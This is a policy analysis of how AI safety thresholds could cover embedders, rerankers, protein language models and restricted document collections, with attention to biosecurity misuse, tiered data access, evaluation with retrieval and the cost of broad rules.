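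ESM-2's probabilities help predict what a mutation will do, even if nobody has ever made or measured it, so a good prediction could save a scientist an experiment. A text embedder's numbers help find passages that already exist. Gemini Embedding 2 could save a scientist time looking for a published paper on a viral mutation, but it would return nothing useful if the corpus contained no such paper.

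Protein models and text embedders therefore pose risks in different ways. ESM-2 learned patterns in proteins during training, and anyone with its weights can apply them to a new sequence. A text embedder may also have learned some biology from its training text, especially if it began as a large language model. But the experiments on text embedders measured how well they find passages or how much of a text their embeddings reveal. None showed an embedder predicting the effect of a mutation, so the results for protein models aren't evidence about text embedders.

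A text embedder trained on virology papers would fall between general text embedders and protein models. It would share a domain with the protein models and might be unusually good at finding dangerous documents, but only in a corpus that contained them. Testing how well it ranked papers would not measure its ability to judge mutations.

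## How could thresholds be written to deal with enabling components?

Embedders and retrievers are enabling components, meaning they can help a person or a generator write something but write nothing themselves. A rule strict enough to cover a protein language model such as ESM-2 could also burden a huge number of ordinary search tools, and loosening it to spare them could miss ESM-2. There are at least five ways to write such a rule. Supporters of these approaches mostly had chatbots or biological models in mind, so much of what follows about text embedders is inference from their proposals.

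### Exempt models that generate nothing

The simplest rule would exempt any model that outputs only vectors, scores or selected documents. The European Commission's test for general-purpose models already works roughly this way.

The best argument for exempting text embedders is based on the purpose of thresholds. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that safety frameworks are most valuable when a frontier model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Its example of an existing tool is a search engine. A text embedder is a component of a search engine, so on this view it belongs with the tools that companies compare their models against. The Forum doesn't propose exempting embedders. An exemption would also be easy to apply, since anyone can see what a model outputs without running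 a dangerous test.

But the type of output is a poor guide to what a model can do. The exemption would cover ESM-2 and any embedder whose weights can still generate text. A drafter could limit the exemption to models that learned mainly from ordinary text and can't easily be made to generate it. Developers would then have to check both conditions, and the rule would be much less simple.

An exemption could also hide what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. Suppose five successive embedders each raise novices' success rate on a test task by 3 percentage points, and a company would worry about a rise of 10. No single embedder would seem important compared with the one before it, but together they would add 15 points. The company would notice only if it kept measuring search against a fixed baseline.

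### Test the generator with its search tools

Alternatively, a framework could leave retrievers unrated and require developers to test each generator with the best retrieval it is likely to get, and to repeat the test when the retriever or corpus changes significantly.

*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* comes close to this. It is a template from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. Under this template, testers who want to show that a model can't do a dangerous task should try as hard to make it succeed as a malicious person with the weights would. That includes connecting the model to "whatever tools and plugins will maximize its odds of success", which is almost the same wording as Microsoft's.

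This approach measures the combination that people would use, whereas testing a generator without search can underestimate what the generator can do. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) similarly argues that no single model, database or laboratory determines the risk from AI in biology, and that evaluators should ask whether a combination gives people new speed, scale, access or autonomy.

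The hard part is defining a material change. METR recommends a new evaluation when a model has at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one tested, and at least every six months to catch improvements made after training. A new search tool fits the six-month rule better than the compute rule. The compute-equivalent gain from retrieval varies so much between exams that, if it also counted toward the compute rule, the choice of exam would determine whether the developer had to retest.

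A more practical trigger, again an inference, would be a rise in the score on a fixed set of difficult but harmless questions. The developer would run these whenever the search tool changed, and repeat the dangerous-capability tests if the score rose by, say, five points. That would have detected GPT-5's 14-point gain from a better embedder. It wouldn't detect the effect of a new specialist corpus unless some of the questions were about its subject, so connecting a sensitive collection should also trigger the dangerous-capability tests, whatever the score.

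This approach has two gaps. A developer can't test with a private corpus it has never seen, and the test doesn't cover people who use a retriever without a generator.

### Give specialised models thresholds of their own

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI by Carter and Butchello (2026), proposes separate risk levels for biological models. A tool's level depends mainly on how useful its abilities would be for misuse. It may be higher if the developers used new experimental data, if the tool can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. The framework also considers tools that only predict the properties of pathogens, so a model isn't exempt just because it doesn't generate anything.

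| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it as an online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Scores whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learned from a broad range of proteins or genomes, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
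| 4, high | Learned from high-risk pathogen genomes, with new experiments to validate it | Such users with a specific project | Such users with a reason to need it |

ESM-2 looks most like the example at level 2, though Carter and Butchello don't rate it. If it belongs there, anyone could use it through a website, but only identifiable users could download it. It is too late to restrict downloads of ESM-2, because its weights are already public.

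Biological models need their own rules partly because the usual safeguards don't fit them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model. METR's template also treats them separately, excluding any model with special training on chemical or biological data from its lighter set of checks, however weak the model's general abilities.

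Luhachack and colleagues suggest writing such rules as "if–then" statements. For example, if a model becomes good at predicting the traits of many different microbes from their genomes, evaluators should check whether it can also predict traits such as transmissibility. Further steps could include controlled testing and a review of benefits and risks before wide release. They offer these as illustrations, not validated thresholds.

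The main weakness is that measurement is difficult. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there are no established best practices for assigning risk levels, and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. Text embedders are even harder to rate, because the human trials so far haven't measured how much a better embedder helps people. A company could set a limit of, say, ten points of uplift over the search engines of 2023, but it would need something like the four-group trial to find out whether an embedder had reached it.

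### Let an embedder inherit its parent's duties

Some embedding models began as frontier generative models, and a rule could apply the parent model's obligations to them. There is no ready-made proposal for this. The closest existing practice is that Google and the European Commission both treat versions from one training run as the same model.

The argument for inheritance is about protecting the model's weights. Google divides its safeguards into security measures, which stop people stealing or altering a model's weights, and deployment measures, such as refusal training and monitoring. For dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, it recommends security meant to stop insiders and non-state attackers. If Google turned a model with those capabilities into an embedder and published weights that could still generate text, attackers would have less need to steal the original.

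The deployment measures apply less well to embedders. An embedder doesn't generate answers that it could withhold, and its parent model's refusal training doesn't seem to carry over to search. BehnamGhader and colleagues want researchers to develop retrievers that fail on malicious requests but still work on harmless ones. Until such retrievers exist, developers won't know how to comply with a rule that requires embedders to refuse malicious requests.

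A proportionate version, by inference, would apply mainly when a developer publishes the weights. By default, the embedder would keep its parent model's rating until the developer had seriously tried and failed to make it generate text, including with some further training. This check matters less when customers receive only vectors from an online service, because they gain no access to the parent's abilities.

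Ancestry is still a poor measure of how well an embedder searches. Nemotron-3-Embed-8B is one of the strongest embedders, but its parent was a small chat model well behind the frontier. An inheritance rule would probably set no special requirements for it, but might set many for a worse embedder made from a frontier model. The rule protects against leaking a generator but does little about dangerous search.

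### Control the documents and leave the retriever alone

Most of what a retriever contributes comes from its corpus. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could put dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let its model consult it only when serving trusted users. A verified vaccine researcher and an anonymous member of the public could then use the same generator and embedder, but only the researcher's questions would reach that database. This works only while the company controls the database.

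Controlling access to the documents also works against every kind of retriever, because someone who can't get into the collection can't search it with a new embedder, an old one or BM25.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for grading biological data. It defines five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The higher levels cover data from which an AI model could learn progressively more dangerous things about viruses, up to data on variants more harmful than the known forms. Level 1 requires managed access, level 2 adds identity checks, level 3 adds approval of the particular use, and level 4 adds pre-screening.

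At levels 3 and 4, Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the data in a "trusted research environment". Researchers would send code to run on the data, and only checked results would leave. OpenSAFELY already does this for health records in England. The proposal covers data for training models, but a similar environment could hold a search system, with checks on which passages leave it.

Bloomfield and colleagues advise these environments to store derived features, such as embeddings, rather than raw sequences where feasible. But researchers have reconstructed short texts from their embeddings in experiments, so embeddings may protect the originals less than this advice assumes. Those experiments used text, however, and biological sequences may behave differently. Anyone writing this advice into a rule should ask for inversion tests first.

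This approach cannot restrict documents that are already public, so Bloomfield and colleagues concentrate on new data. Jassi Pannu, one of their co-authors, argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to risky data but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously. She also points out that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky. Yassif, writing for NTI, supports tiered access but considers it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough.

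Even narrow controls face objections. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt such controls would achieve much, because people who design biological molecules often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The World Health Organization stresses that countries need to share pathogen genomes to detect and respond to epidemics. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the concern that the data levels could hinder this sharing. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but this helps only after people have recognised the outbreak.

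Somebody also has to decide who counts as trusted. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse biological questions appropriately, recommends that verified scientists should get access to some restricted content under institutional oversight, but notes that AI biosecurity has no systematic way to verify them yet. *Know your scientist* is more optimistic, and suggests that companies hosting biological models could start verifying users through their terms of service and have research institutions vouch for them. But Carter and Butchello warn that such checks tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions, and one of their interviewees wanted a human to review applications. A weak version of document control could therefore exclude an independent scientist in a poor country while admitting a malicious employee of a famous university.

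### Six cases

The table applies the five approaches to six cases. All entries are inferences, because none of the proposals covers every case. The research agent is a generator that searches scientific papers under a publisher's licence, and the index holds embeddings of a company's restricted laboratory reports.

| Case | Exempt by output | Test generator with retrieval | Separate thresholds | Inherited duties | Document control |
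|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text embedder | Exempt | Tested only as a generator's tool | No usable threshold yet | None, unless its parent crossed a threshold | Free to use |
| Reranker | Exempt if it returns only scores | Tested only as a generator's tool | No usable threshold yet | None, unless its parent crossed a threshold | Free to use |
| Research agent with a licensed corpus | Covered, because it writes | Covered, with a new test if the corpus changes materially | Covers only specialised models inside it | The generator keeps its own duties | Publisher checks users if the papers are sensitive |
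| Embedder made from a frontier model | Exempt | Tested only as a generator's tool | No usable threshold yet | Covered until the developer shows it can't write | Free to use, even if its weights can write |
| Protein language model | Exempt | Tested only if an agent uses it | Covered | None if trained from scratch | Model is free to use; new training data may be restricted |
| Index of restricted documents | Outside the rule, because it isn't a model | Included only if testers can search it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered like the documents |

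The research agent is the easiest case to bring under a rule, but how it is tested would depend on the approach. Suppose it answers 40% of a set of expert questions with ordinary web search and 55% with the licensed papers, and the company's threshold is 50%. An exemption based on output leaves the agent inside the framework but doesn't specify which search tool testers should use, so the company could test it with web search and find it below the threshold. If the rule required testing with the best retrieval the agent is likely to have, it would be above the threshold.

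The last three cases each need a different approach: inherited duties for a frontier generator hidden inside an embedder, separate thresholds for the protein model, and document control for the index. A drafter who chose only one of these would leave the other two cases largely uncovered.

Apart from a threshold that nobody can yet measure, none of the approaches would directly restrict an ordinary general-purpose embedder or reranker. Testing the generator would still account for what these components add.

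### When different companies supply the parts

Suppose a drug company builds a research agent using one firm's embedder, another firm's generator and papers from a publisher. Each supplier could truthfully say that its own product was below every threshold.

Luhachack and colleagues recommend governing the connections between parts as well as the parts. For example, the same biological model poses different risks when connected to a chat window than when connected to a laboratory robot. An agent without tools may need only ordinary guidance, while one that can reach data repositories or order materials may need formal controls. They do not specify which company should do what, and they warn that the costs could fall unevenly.

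The work could be divided by giving each company duties that match what it knows and controls, though this is again an inference. The generator's developer would test with the best public search tools and keep the refusals and monitoring working. The owner of the papers would decide who may search them and keep a record. The embedder's developer would publish search scores and say whether the weights can still generate text. Only the drug company knows the whole combination, so it would have to report when it connected a sensitive collection.

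The company running the search system may be able to do little more than report. A drug company, for example, probably has no staff who test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the generator provider's terms of service may forbid the questions needed for the test. The generator's developer could instead run the test through a temporary connection to the company's search system. The developer would see the passages retrieved during the test but wouldn't need a copy of the whole collection.

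Contracts could support this arrangement. Carter and Butchello suggest that licences for riskier biological tools should forbid further sharing, and that developers should consider clauses requiring users to keep built-in safeguards. A publisher could similarly require customers to notify it before connecting its papers to an AI agent. These terms would not stop a malicious operator who lied about what it was building. If that operator ran an open-weight generator and embedder on its own computers, only the owner of the documents could stop it.

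### What an embedding provider can see

A company that offers an embedder online receives the text of every passage and query customers send, so it seems well placed to notice misuse. Carter and Butchello recommend online access for biological tools partly for this reason. The host can look for unusual numbers or patterns of queries, screen what users enter and ask heavy users for more information.

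These methods would probably work less well for text embedders. Heavy use is normal, since a customer with a million passages has to send all of them to build an index. The content is also ambiguous, because someone who embeds 10,000 virology papers could easily be developing a vaccine. If the customer compares vectors in its own database, the provider never learns which documents the search returned. When an agent writes the queries, the embedding provider sees short search phrases, while the generator's provider sees the user's request.

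When misuse is rare, a filter also produces many false alarms for each real case it catches. Suppose a provider receives 10 million queries a day, ten of them from people looking for help with a weapon. A filter catches nine of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless queries. Staff would have to check about 10,000 false alarms to find the nine real cases, or roughly 1,100 for each.

Closer monitoring would also reduce privacy, because the provider would have to inspect confidential documents that customers sent only to make them searchable. Anyone who objected, for good or bad reasons, could switch to keyword search or download an embedder, whose developer would see none of the text they put through it.

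### The cost of covering too much

A rule that covered every embedder would affect a very large number of users. Developers share open models mainly through Hugging Face. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* analysed the platform's 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The most popular was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedder with 255.4 million downloads in the previous 30 days. The three categories that contain most embedders and rerankers accounted for about 28% of downloads in the sample, or roughly 800 million, compared with 17.6% for text generators.

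Download counts don't measure the number of users. Friedman explains that Hugging Face records a download each time a person or program fetches certain files, so an automated system that starts up every hour can be counted many times. A company may also download a model once and use it for years. The figures still show how deeply embedders are built into ordinary software, and other counts support this. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) gives 1.55 billion downloads of the same embedder over seven months, or about 220 million a month. According to pepy.tech's *sentence-transformers*, programmers and automated systems recently downloaded a popular software library for embedding and reranking 22.3 million times in 30 days.

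A rule could reduce this burden by covering only large embedders. The model at the top of Friedman's list has 22.7 million parameters and 254 million downloads in a Hugging Face listing. The same listing shows only 18,900 downloads for NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2, which has about 350 times as many parameters (8 billion). Larger embedders also tend to search better, so a size threshold would exempt most users and still cover many of the strongest models. But size doesn't indicate what a model is for, and a small protein model could matter more than a large text embedder.

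New rules would also do little about the copies people already have. The AI Wire reports that none of the 25 most downloaded models dates from 2026 and 13 date from 2022. Someone who wanted to avoid a rule on new embedders could keep using an old one and make up some of the difference in performance with a better agent.

Non-generative models also have defensive uses, which a broad rule could slow down. O'Brien and colleagues used one, ModernBERT, to help filter their training data. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and ModernBERT then scored the text of each to identify those that concerned dual-use biology. In the final stage of training, keywords alone would have removed 9.4% of the documents, while the two steps together removed 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model on the filtered data.

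Protein models could help with screening in a similar way. Companies that make DNA to order check whether customers are asking for dangerous sequences, but AI tools can now design working molecules that don't resemble any known molecule. Luhachack and colleagues recommend screening that also considers a molecule's structure and function. Models like ESM-2 are obvious candidates for this, though that is an inference, as Luhachack and colleagues don't name ESM-2.

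These defensive uses create a problem for any threshold based on how well a model finds dangerous material. A good filter has to recognise the same documents that a malicious person would want to find, so the best filters could receive the highest risk ratings. An exemption for defensive work would have to depend on who was using the model and on what documents, because a defender and a malicious user could be using identical weights.
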